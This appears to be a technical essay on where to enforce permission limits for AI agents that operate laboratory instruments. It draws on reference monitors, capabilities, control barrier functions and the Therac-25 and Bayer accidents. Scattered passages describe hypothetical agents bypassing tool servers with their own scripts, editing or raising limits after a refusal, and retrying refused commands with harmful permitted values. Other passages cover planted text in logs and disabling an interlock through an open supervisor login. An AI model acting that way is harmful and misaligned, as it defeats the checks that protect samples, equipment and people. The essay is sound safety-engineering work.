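# Instrument-Level Permissions for AI Agents: Limits That Hold When the Agent Misreads Its Instructions

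## How an AI agent operates an instrument, and where a permission can be placed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that other software provides. Some of these tools now control physical equipment. Agents move detectors at X-ray facilities, write recipes for coating chambers and calibrate trapped-ion experiments. Here, an instrument is any physical device that accepts commands from software, from a pump to an electron microscope.

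An instrument-level permission is a rule about which commands a device will carry out, checked by software or hardware outside the agent's control. Such rules are much older than language models; a centrifuge that will not spin with its lid open follows one. Agents make them more pressing because a language model can misunderstand a person and then issue a well-formed command that nobody wanted. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, and recommend treating an agent that controls instruments as a "fallible operator". Whether a rule still holds when the agent makes a mistake depends largely on where it is placed between the typed instruction and the instrument's moving parts.

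### The path of a command

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) records one command from its start. On 19 May 2026, a scientist at a beamline at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, a station where X-rays from an accelerator reach a sample, typed a request for an automatic scan. The scan was to read a detector current while two motors each moved over a range of 0 to 5. The scientist gave no units, though one motor turns the detector and the other slides it.

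The sentence went to a language model together with a list of the available tools. A model produces only text. A tool call is a piece of that text, in a fixed format, that names a function and gives its arguments. The program around the model, called the harness, finds the call and sends it on. In Berkeley, the calls configured a separate service with the two motors and the range, then started the scan. The service then chose each position without further input from the model.

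A tool server receives the call and translates it into an operation that the laboratory's software can perform. The server may be part of the control software or a separate program on another computer. Du and colleagues advise splitting it into a front end that communicates with the agent and a worker that issues instrument commands one at a time.

The next layer is software that most laboratories had before they used agents. A driver turns general commands into the signals that a particular device accepts. Anthropic gives the example of "set temperature" in its announcement of the Model Hardware Standard, its specification for agents that operate physical devices. A control application does the same for a whole machine and provides the panels that human operators use. Many X-ray facilities use EPICS, a networked control system in which each motor position or temperature is a named value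 that other programs can read or write.

The device controller and the actuator come last in the chain. The controller is a small dedicated computer in or beside the instrument, and its built-in program is called firmware. The actuator is the part that physically acts, such as a motor, a valve or a heater. One sputtering system, which coats glass with layers about a nanometre thick, relies on controllers for precise timing. According to Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the Windows workstation that runs the system cannot keep time accurately enough to work the shutter. The agent, two levels above the controllers, writes a recipe. The workstation interprets it and sends the motor controllers short, self-contained sequences, such as opening the shutter for a set time.

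Replies travel back up the same path and can be misleading. The sputtering system reports a command as successful once the control application has accepted it. If a safety mechanism then blocks the action, the refusal appears only in an event log. Penkov and colleagues also found that the software accepted one form of command but discarded it without recording it anywhere, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off.

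AI agents increasingly connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets language models discover and call external tools. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a host, which is the application the person uses, and clients within it that each connect to exactly one server. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies the tool's arguments and their types in machine-readable form. The model picks a tool, the client sends its name and arguments, and the server runs the operation and returns the result. The specification requires servers to validate inputs, but the server's author decides what counts as a valid temperature. As Model Context Protocol (2026) announced,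 the protocol has had no session linking each request to the previous one since July 2026. To enforce a rule about accumulated exposure, the server or the instrument must therefore keep its own record.

### Where a limit can sit

An enforcement point is a place on this path where something checks a command and can refuse it. Two kinds of check are common. A device bound is a numerical limit on one setting of one device, such as a maximum voltage. An interlock blocks an action while the machine is in a dangerous state, regardless of who gave the command.

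People put limits in six places, and only four of them are enforcement points in this sense.

| Place | Who can change it | If the model misunderstands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whoever writes the agent's instructions | May fail, since the model has to read and apply the rule |
| Model's training | The company that trains the model | May fail; training can make errors rarer |
| Tool server | The programmer who maintains it | Holds for calls that go through this server |
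| Driver or control application | Instrument staff or the vendor | Holds for every program that goes through it |
| Controller firmware | The manufacturer, or a technician with access to the settings | Holds for all software above the controller |
| Hard-wired interlock | Someone with access to the wiring | Holds whatever any software sends |

Prompts and training both act through the model's understanding, which may be wrong. Du and colleagues note that a prompt can describe a constraint, but the model may interpret or apply it incorrectly. A well-trained model may, usefully, be more likely to ask which unit a person meant, but training is even harder for a laboratory to rely on than a prompt, because the laboratory cannot inspect the model to find where the maximum temperature is set.

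From the tool server downwards, ordinary program logic or circuitry checks each request. dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, built a server for electron microscopes that accepts stage tilts between −80° and +80° and exposures from a thousandth of a second to a minute. The server rejects a request for a 95° tilt before it reaches the microscope software, however the model phrased it. They tested this only on a simulator and call the property "bounded execution" rather than safety. *APEXA* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for motors at an X-ray facility, where server code runs five fixed checks, including checks on speed and travel limits, before sending any motor command.

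An agent may be able to bypass a tool server. If it can write and run code on a computer connected to the control system, its script can open its own connection to that system. Du and colleagues therefore want limits placed in the firmware or the control layer where possible, and in tool code otherwise. For EPICS, they propose a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would expose a chosen set of values, read-only unless a workflow needs to write to them, and changing the agent's code could not remove these restrictions.

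A limit in the control application covers more, since people and agents both use the application. Penkov and colleagues put their interlocks on the path that also serves the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops a person at the panel also stops the agent. The limit still doesn't cover actions that bypass the application. Du and colleagues describe a queue program that runs one operation at a time, so it rejects an agent's attempt to move a motor during a scan. It cannot detect a second program that writes directly to the same motor, or an operator who moves the motor by hand.

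Pandolfi and colleagues rely on the bottom of the path to prevent damage and injury. Device controllers enforce motion limits, and independent hardware systems control radiation and access to enclosures. Both refuse unsafe commands regardless of their source. These protections are coarse, however. A thermal cut-out that opens a heater's circuit at 120 °C may prevent a fire, but it doesn't protect a cell culture that dies at a much lower temperature.

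Most of what writers often call protection in "the hardware layer" is software that sits below the agent. Penkov and colleagues apply their interlocks on what they call the hardware thread, a strand of the control program. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, protect a trapped-ion experiment with a filter that is also a program and sits above the tool server. Their agent can connect only to the filter and has no command shell or other route to the equipment, so it cannot bypass the check when it misreads its instructions. But a software limit, unlike a cut-out in the heater's wiring, can contain bugs, and someone with the right access can edit it from a keyboard.

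### A sample at 98 degrees

Suppose a researcher writes "warm the sample to 98", meaning 98 °F, which is about body temperature (36.7 °C). The agent reads the number as Celsius and sends 98 °C to the heating block that holds the sample. The call is correctly formed and the block accepts settings from 4 to 110 °C, so it heats the sample almost to boiling.

Suppose the agent's prompt also includes a rule against heating any sample above 42 °C. This may well work, since a careful model would notice the conflict and check with the researcher. But the same model that misread the request has to interpret the rule. It might apply the rule only to some other kind of sample, treat the researcher's explicit number as an exception, or lose track of the rule in a long session.

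If the 42 °C limit is in the driver instead, the outcome no longer depends on whether the agent reads its instructions correctly, because the driver compares 98 with 42 and rejects the command. The 110 °C maximum was also a device bound, but the manufacturer chose it to protect the block, whereas the laboratory chose 42 °C to protect what goes into the block. Typed units would not have stopped this command. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a proposed agent-to-instrument protocol that exists so far only as a design, requires every value to carry its unit. That would have helped if "98 °F" had reached the driver, but here the agent chose the wrong unit before it made the call, and 98 °C is a valid quantity.

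The agent learns of the refusal and may try again. MCP has servers report an out-of-range value to the model so that the model can adjust the call and retry. Similarly, when a motor position breaks a limit in the X-ray automation system in *EAA* (2026), the agent receives the error and revises its call. In the heating example, the agent might go back to the researcher, or it might equally try 41 °C, which the driver would accept because it is under the maximum.

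The sample needed 37 °C. At 41 °C many mammalian cells are under heat stress, so the experiment may be lost even though the block carried out only permitted commands. The laboratory could lower the bound to 38 °C, but that would rule out any later experiment with a legitimate need for 42 °C. A bound has to allow every experiment the device is meant to run, so it cannot pick out the one temperature this sample needs. Wang and colleagues likewise restrict their filter to enforcing electrical limits, and it does not check whether an experiment makes sense.

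### Four causes of a bad command

In the heating block example, the request allowed two readings and the agent took the wrong one. Pandolfi and colleagues recorded a milder case in the same control system. A scientist asked for a panel to operate a sample-transfer mechanism and named the motors in everyday terms. The agent flagged one name as uncertain, but it assigned another, "LL Z", to the wrong device without comment, and the scientist had to correct it. The laboratory agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) has a tool for asking the scientist questions at any time, but the tool helps only when the agent notices the ambiguity.

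An agent can issue a bad command even when the instruction was clear, if it reasons wrongly about the physical world. Besides the 95° tilt, dos Reis and Dravid mention negative exposure times and image regions outside the image. A range check catches those. It would not have caught the mistake Anthropic reports from Genentech, where researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that errors from foaming samples were a physical failure and not a software bug. An agent that blamed the software could keep issuing commands that are within range but useless.

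Text planted in the agent's input can also produce a bad command. Agents read logs, error messages and documents, and a model can mistake a sentence in one of them for an instruction. Wang and colleagues designed their filter to handle this as well as reasoning errors. The danger depends on which tools a person combines. In its discussion of data theft, Model Context Protocol (2026) treats the risk as a property of the whole session, since no single server accounts for it. For an instrument, the worrying combination would be an agent that reads text from strangers and can also move motors. A device bound works as well here as it does against an honest mistake, because the driver checks the number regardless of why the agent sent it.

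Deliberate misuse differs from misreading because the agent may have understood the request exactly. The 42 °C limit still applies to someone who can only type requests to the agent, but someone who can edit the driver's settings can change it, so it matters who has access to each limit. Misuse may not need an extreme setting, because ordinary volumes and temperatures in the right order can produce a harmful substance. Anthropic says it is developing further safeguards against misuse of physical equipment. Penkov and colleagues have not tested their controls against deliberate attack and do not claim that they would withstand one.

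## The theoretical case for limits that do not rely on the agent's understanding

The argument for checking commands outside the agent comes partly from computer security, where engineers had to share one machine among people they did not all trust, and partly from control theory, where engineers wanted to use controllers too complicated to verify. In both fields, they worked out what a separate, simpler part could guarantee no matter what the untrusted part did.

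### A checker that every command has to pass

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted to process classified and unclassified material on the same computers for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that planned for a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs on the machine. The panel based its solution on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do.

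A reference monitor must check every access attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system suspended that check while it handled input and output for the program, so the protection also depended on the operating system. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was too large to analyse fully.

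The 42 °C limit on the heating block can fail in the same ways. If a maintenance script can send commands straight to the block's controller, those commands bypass the driver's check. If the agent can edit the file that contains the number 42, the check isn't tamper-proof, and an agent that mistakes a refusal for a software fault might raise the number in good faith. The size requirement is easier to meet with a short comparison of two numbers than with a large control application. It also rules out using the language model as the checker, since nobody can test a model on every sentence a scientist might type. Anderson wrote that if a "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system to test it, fails, the system's security is still unknown. Similarly, a thousand correctly read requests don't prove that the agent will read the next one correctly.

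A standard meant for malicious users also suits an agent that only makes mistakes, because such an agent may keep varying a refused request until the device accepts it. A limit that stops only the first careless attempt is too weak for that. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the reference monitor to the tool calls of software agents for much the same reason. Anderson's panel assumed that the system identifies its users correctly and that the hardware works. A laboratory cannot assume the second, because a thermometer may be wrong.

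### The access a task needs

A checker also needs a sensible list of permissions. The principle of least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* credits this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work. Their companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

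An agent that only plots temperatures should therefore have no right to change them, and an agent that warms one sample needs the right to control only one block. Complete mediation matters when those rights change. Suppose a technician replaces a sturdy sample with living cells at noon and withdraws the agent's right to heat the block. A tool server that relies on a stored approval from that morning would still let the agent heat the cells.

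Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, apply least privilege to agents that use calendars and websites. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. An agent with read-only access to the calendar cannot delete events, however it interprets "find room". They state that access control keeps actions within the permissions but cannot ensure that the agent takes the correct action. If the person who sets the permissions forgets a restriction, the system cannot enforce it.

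Deciding an agent's permissions in advance is harder in research, because the next step of an experiment often depends on the last result. Nobody may know in the morning which settings the agent will need by the afternoon. The easy solution is to grant the agent access to everything, but then the checker will block very little.

### An obedient program with two sources of authority

Sometimes a program causes damage by doing exactly what a user asked. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating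 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on.

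An agent that holds an instrument's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose staff at an X-ray facility give an agent access to three sample stages, and a visiting student, who may use only one of them, asks it to "move the stage to 40". The agent picks the wrong stage, and the control system accepts its credentials and moves another group's sample. Limiting the stage to positions from 0 to 50 doesn't help, because 40 is a normal position. If the student's session had given the agent a capability for the student's stage alone, the command would have failed. Text planted in a log file could still lead the agent to misuse that stage, but the agent couldn't reach the others.

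Capabilities would not have saved the sample at 98 °C, though, because the researcher who typed the request had permission to heat that block, and the agent used that permission on the researcher's behalf.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider's 2000 paper established which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. His monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. It can base this decision on everything that has happened so far, but not on what will happen later or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

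This restricts the enforceable rules in three ways. A rule must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some definite bad thing never happens.

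A monitor can enforce the rule "Never set the block above 42 °C" because a single identifiable command violates it. A monitor can also enforce rules that depend on earlier events. Schneider gives a two-state monitor that stops a program from sending messages once it has read a file. A laboratory could use the same design to keep a chamber closed after the heater has run, until the thermometer reads below 40 °C.

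"The heater must eventually switch off" is not a safety property, because at any moment the switch-off might still come. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes it one, because any run in which the heater is still on after ten minutes has broken the rule. A monitor that can only refuse commands still couldn't enforce the deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which analyzes safeguards for AI systems, states that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can decide only on information that it observes.

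A monitor that receives only commands also cannot enforce the rule "do what the scientist meant". Suppose two laboratories send the same command, 98 °C, to identical heating blocks. One wants to separate strands of DNA, which takes roughly that temperature. The other wants body temperature, about 98 °F, and has confused the units. The monitor cannot allow the first run and refuse the second, because it receives the same command for both.

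The laboratory could also show the monitor the typed request and have a second language model judge whether the command fits it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses this arrangement for agents that use tools. A gate can enforce a rule about meaning exactly only if something gives it correct answers about meaning. If the judge makes mistakes, the gate will let through some harmful commands, block some good ones, or both. Ray proves that, for a single decision, there is a best trade-off between these two errors that no method using the same information can beat. A second model may still be useful, but it reads the same ambiguous sentence as the first, so its protection also depends on understanding.

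Ray also takes into account that many actions are irreversible. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold payments back until the confirmation arrived, but a gate that has to decide before each payment goes out cannot. The same problem arises with pumps, which cannot take acid back out of a flask if the neutralising step never comes.

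By Schneider's result, monitors in sequence enforce all their rules together, so a laboratory can put its 42 °C limit in the driver without changing the manufacturer's 110 °C limit. A stricter rule also enforces every weaker rule that it implies, so a monitor that forbids everything satisfies any safety property. But Schneider warns that an over-strict rule also stops harmless runs, as a 38 °C limit on the heating block would.

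### Processes that continue after a refusal

Stopping a program usually stops its effects, but a physical process can continue on its own, and control engineers design for this. For example, a chemical reaction may keep producing heat after the instrument driver rejects the agent's last command, and that command may have been the one to open the cooling valve.

One of their designs is the Simplex architecture. A complicated controller runs the equipment in normal conditions while a simple controller, which engineers can verify, stands by. A switch monitors the equipment and transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the equipment back to safety. Here the agent would be the complicated controller, and the simple one might turn the heater off and open the cooling valve. Working out how early to switch is difficult, because some reactions will overheat even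 with full cooling once they pass a certain point.

A control barrier function works more gradually, by adjusting commands near the edge of the safe region. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, gives the standard formulation. Let x be the state of the equipment, such as its temperatures and positions, and let u be the command. The state changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

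where f(x) is what the equipment does by itself and g(x)u is the effect of the command. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it, so h measures the remaining margin. The filter accepts u only if

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when the margin is zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all at the boundary. If every safe state has at least one available command that meets the condition, equipment that starts in the safe region and receives only such commands stays there. When the agent's command does not meet the condition, the filter sends the nearest command that does.

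Here is one step for the heating block, with invented numbers. The room is at 20 °C, and the sample's temperature T changes each minute by u − 0.05(T − 20), where u is the heating rate in degrees per minute. The limit is 42 °C, so h = 42 − T, and we take α(h) = 0.5h. The condition becomes

u ≤ 0.05(T − 20) + 0.5(42 − T)

At 40 °C the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. An agent trying to reach 98 °C asks for u = 8, which would warm the sample by 7 °C per minute and take it past the limit in about 17 seconds. The filter sends 2 instead, and the sample warms by 1 °C per minute. At 41 °C the maximum falls to 1.55. At 42 °C it is 1.1, just enough to replace the heat lost to the room, so the temperature stops rising.

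The guarantee holds only if the model and the sensor are accurate. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the filter will hold the sample at 45 °C. Real instruments also take commands at intervals, and the state can drift between commands. And if a reaction makes heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no command meets the condition. The engineer then has to define a smaller safe region, for example by limiting how much reagent can be in the vessel at once.

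*Safe-SDL* presents the smallest correction as a way to preserve scientific intent. That seems doubtful, because the nearest permitted value may be no closer to what the scientist wanted. Cells that needed 37 °C would spend the run at 42 °C. Unless the filter reports the change, the agent may also record a normal heating step. With a plain refusal, the agent at least learns that something is wrong.

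### What Safe-SDL proposes and what it has tested

*Safe-SDL* starts from the same problem as the 98 °C command, which it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap": a model can write a correctly formed command that is physically dangerous. It puts the language model in a planning layer with no direct control of equipment. Below that, a safety kernel checks each planned step against written constraints, such as those on temperature, chemical compatibility, robot exclusion zones and step order. The barrier functions run in a third layer, on dedicated hardware.

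For each operation, the planner submits a request, and the system locks the equipment involved, simulates the change and tests the simulated path against the constraints. It sends the command only after these steps, and sensors must then confirm that the intended change took place. This check would catch the commands that the sputtering system silently discarded.

In the framework's main example, a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C and the kernel rejects the command, so the planner revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A limit on volume alone might have let the original command through, because the danger came from the speed of the reaction. The check depends on the simulation having the right heat model, which may not exist for a new reaction.

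*Safe-SDL*, which describes itself as Version 1.0, does not test the complete framework and leaves empirical deployment results to future versions. Its case studies draw on other systems, and it cites benchmarks on which language models often fail to recognise laboratory hazards. These suggest that models make dangerous mistakes, but they don't measure how many of the mistakes the kernel would catch. The framework also defines useful measures, including the rate of false alarms and the delay before an intervention, but gives no values for them.

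*Safe-SDL* also needs evidence for its claim that harm would have to get through several independent layers. The simulation, the kernel and the barrier filter might all rely on one thermometer. The paper describes a synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The automated system went on to the next steps, and more checks on the same reading would not have helped, because the mass spectrometer couldn't tell the two compounds apart.

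### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much a limit could help:

Executed harmful commands = n × p × (1 − c × e)

Here n is the number of commands, p is the share of them that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful commands that a bound can express, meaning that some rule on the device could tell them apart from acceptable ones. The reliability of enforcement, e, is the chance that the check stops one of these expressible harmful commands. The values below are invented.

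With 10,000 commands and p = 0.001, the agent issues 10 harmful commands on average. If c = 0.8 and e = 0.999, the device carries out an average of 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.999), or about 2, of them.

| Situation | c | e | Harmful commands executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | n/a | 10 |
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| Perfect enforcement | 0.8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Unreliable enforcement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
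| Rules that cover more harms | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| Same error corrupts the bound half the time | 0.8 | 0.4995 | 6.0 |

The second and third rows are almost identical because c limits the gain from better enforcement. Even with perfect enforcement, the device carries out n × p × (1 − c) harmful commands, which here is 2. Once enforcement is good, a laboratory gains more by finding rules that cover more harms. It could also use a better model. Halving p from the starting values would bring the total down to 1 as well, so the case for external limits is no reason to neglect the agent's judgement.

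The last row matters most for how a laboratory sets its limits. Suppose staff let the agent fill in the limits for each run. The agent reads "98" as Celsius, writes a maximum of 98 °C into the driver's settings and then sends 98 °C. The driver compares the two numbers and accepts the command. If this happens with half of the harmful commands that a bound could have caught, e falls to about 0.5 for those commands and the device carries out 6 of the 10. If it happens with all of them, the limit stops none of them. A test that sends excessive commands against a correctly set bound could still show 99.9 per cent reliability, because it would miss the cases in which the bound is wrong too. Someone other than the agent therefore has to set the limit, preferably from information that the agent didn't supply.

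The formula also assumes that the agent does not retry a refused command, but the agent may try again with a permitted value such as 41 °C. If it reissued a quarter of the refused commands in a permitted but still harmful form, the total would rise from 2 to about 4. Ray argues more generally that once refusals change what an agent does next, records of an agent working without limits may not show how well the limits would perform.

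The theory doesn't give actual values for p and c. To estimate p, a laboratory needs measured error rates for agents doing its kind of work. The value of c will vary between instruments, and may be close to 1 for a laser whose main danger is excessive power and close to 0 for a liquid handler that is likely to add the right volume of the wrong reagent. Harm that results from a combination of individually permitted commands lowers c further.

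Published results can look better than they are if readers overlook c. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, caught every violation on two benchmarks, with false alarms in 2.3 to 5.0 per cent of cases, but these figures cover only runs whose actions it could model. To estimate c for an instrument, scientists would have to review commands its agent sent with the limits in place, mark the ones nobody wanted and decide which of those a rule could have caught. If one command in a thousand is harmful, they would need to review about 10,000 to find ten examples.

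## What machine accidents and safety rules say about limits kept outside the control software

Engineers had to decide how far to trust software with dangerous equipment long before anyone connected a language model to an instrument. The best-known failure involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. The case is especially useful because an older machine had one of the same software faults and injured nobody.

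### The Therac-25 and its predecessor

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the older machine, the Therac-20, with a French company. They based it on an accelerator that hospitals had already used without a computer, and added the computer only for convenience. Protective circuits monitored the beam independently of the software, and mechanical interlocks protected against unsafe operation of the rest of the machine. For the Therac-25, which went on sale in late 1982, AECL relied on software for much of this monitoring and protection, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

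The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over a safe area. For X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient received an enormous dose. The computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

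A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, an old unit of absorbed radiation.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | The patient died of cancer in November; the injury would have required a hip replacement |
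| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability and scarring |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis, then death from complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Death after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death in April from complications, in a patient who already had terminal cancer |

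In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program did not register changes made during most of that time. Leveson and Turner explain that one part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the correct treatment. After the first overdose, the machine paused and displayed a message that it had delivered far too little radiation, because the overdose had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue.

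The 1987 accident had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a certain counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass through the set-up routine, but the counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, and the machine fired at full energy with the turntable in a position meant only for an alignment light. The check nearly always worked, but it did not meet the standard of a reference monitor, which has to check every access.

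The Therac-20 had the same software fault that was behind the Tyler accidents. At a University of Chicago teaching centre, the machine's fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students arrived, then the problem stopped for months. The physicist, Frank Borger, found that certain ways of editing the settings triggered the fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

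AECL had received warnings about the missing protection. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a check on the turntable that did not depend on the computer, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it, and four more overdoses followed. When the clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to check the beam current, AECL called it redundant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable only after the sixth accident. The final repair plan, from July 1987, also included a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Ed Miller, an FDA official, later wrote that his agency could not be certain it had found every software fault, but was confident that the added protections would prevent catastrophic results.

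### What carries over to agents

The Therac-20's circuits protected patients from a software fault that nobody knew about. They checked the state of the beam, so they could work without identifying what had gone wrong in the program. A limit in an instrument's driver or wiring can protect against an agent's errors in the same way.

External limits are more important for agents because a laboratory has less hope of removing the fault itself. The hospital physicist in Tyler practised typing fast enough to reproduce the fault at will, and AECL could then change the code. A language model may misread a sentence once and read it correctly the next ten times, and even when the error is repeatable, there is no line of code to correct.

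Another difference weakens the analogy. A strong beam with no target in place is wrong for every patient, so an engineer can build a circuit that blocks it without knowing the prescription. An agent's misreading often leaves the equipment in a normal state that is wrong only for the current job. If a Therac-20 operator had typed 200 rads for a patient who needed 20, the beam circuits would not have stopped the treatment. The 98 °C command to the heating block is closer to this typing error than to the Tyler fault.

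*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review written thirty years after the accidents, finds that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements. In those accidents, the software did what its designers specified, but the specification was wrong. The Therac-25's coding errors were an exception. An interlock's specification can also be wrong, as the heating block's 110 °C maximum was for the cells.

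The Therac-20's interlocks also hid a software fault. The fault only blew fuses, so nobody traced it to the software until after the deaths in Tyler. Meanwhile, AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in a machine without the same protection. Leveson warns that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so years of trouble-free use in one machine do not make it safe in another. A laboratory could make the same mistake with an agent. After a year without damage on a well-protected instrument, staff might conclude that the agent is reliable and connect it to a less protected one, not realizing that the first instrument's driver had been refusing a dangerous command every week. To avoid this, someone has to read the log of refused commands and treat each one as an error by the agent, even though it did no damage.

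Comparing the two machines gives good evidence that hardware can stop a software fault from causing harm, since Borger found the same fault and observed the circuits blocking it. It is weaker evidence that missing interlocks caused the whole series of accidents. Leveson and Turner also blame poor software practice, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injury. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete. The known cases are also not enough to calculate a failure rate. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident, but there is no total for treatments on all eleven machines and no reliable count of smaller overdoses.

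### An interlock that staff had learned to bypass

An interlock protects people only while it is switched on. On 28 August 2008, a tank exploded at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), explains unusually clearly why staff had turned off the most important protection.

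The tank was meant to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by heating it in solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. In a large volume of hot solvent, it decomposes about as fast as it enters, and the solvent absorbs the heat. If the tank is too cool, methomyl accumulates and may then decompose all at once. An interlock in the control system therefore kept the feed valve closed until the tank reached its minimum temperature. Engineers originally set the operating minimum at 85 °C, but later studies led them to raise it to 135 °C.

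The heater wasn't powerful enough to reach the new figure, and operators told the investigators that it could bring the tank only to about 130 °C. Some of them therefore bypassed the interlock when the tank was within 5 to 10 degrees of its operating temperature, opened the valve by hand and let the heat of the reaction raise the temperature the rest of the way. This method had worked before, and CSB (2009) testified to Congress that managers and engineers at the plant had long known about it. The bypass required a password, but supervisors often stayed logged in during start-up so that operators could turn off protections they found troublesome.

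On the night of the explosion, the operators had also skipped filling the tank with hot solvent. About four hours before the explosion, the liquid was at only 60 to 65 °C. The workaround was meant for a temperature shortfall of 5 degrees, but it had also removed the protection against this shortfall of 70 degrees. The CSB estimated that the liquid was at least 40 per cent methomyl by the end, although the cooling system could handle an average of only about 0.5 per cent.

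The plant was also starting up with a new control system, which showed some quantities in unfamiliar units. One operator said that the staff were "pretty much guessing" how much solvent to add. Poorly calibrated instruments and a broken valve made the mixture worse. An interlock is supposed to hold even in circumstances like these, where people misunderstand what a machine is doing.

The most useful part of the report for someone who sets limits for an agent is the operators' reason: they had a legitimate job that the rule did not allow. A laboratory that limits its heating block to 38 °C will give researchers the same reason to switch off the limit as soon as an experiment needs 42 °C. If a busy researcher does so, the agent can set the block to 98 °C. If the researcher can instead raise the limit to 42 °C for one run, the driver will still reject a command for 98 °C. At Bayer, engineers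 could have studied whether a minimum of 130 °C was safe. If it was, they could have changed the setting, and the interlock would still have kept the valve closed at 65 °C.

Leaving supervisor logins open is also a risk with AI agents. An agent running on a workstation under a supervisor's account can bypass an interlock, and it might see the interlock as an obstacle to a routine start-up, as the operators did.

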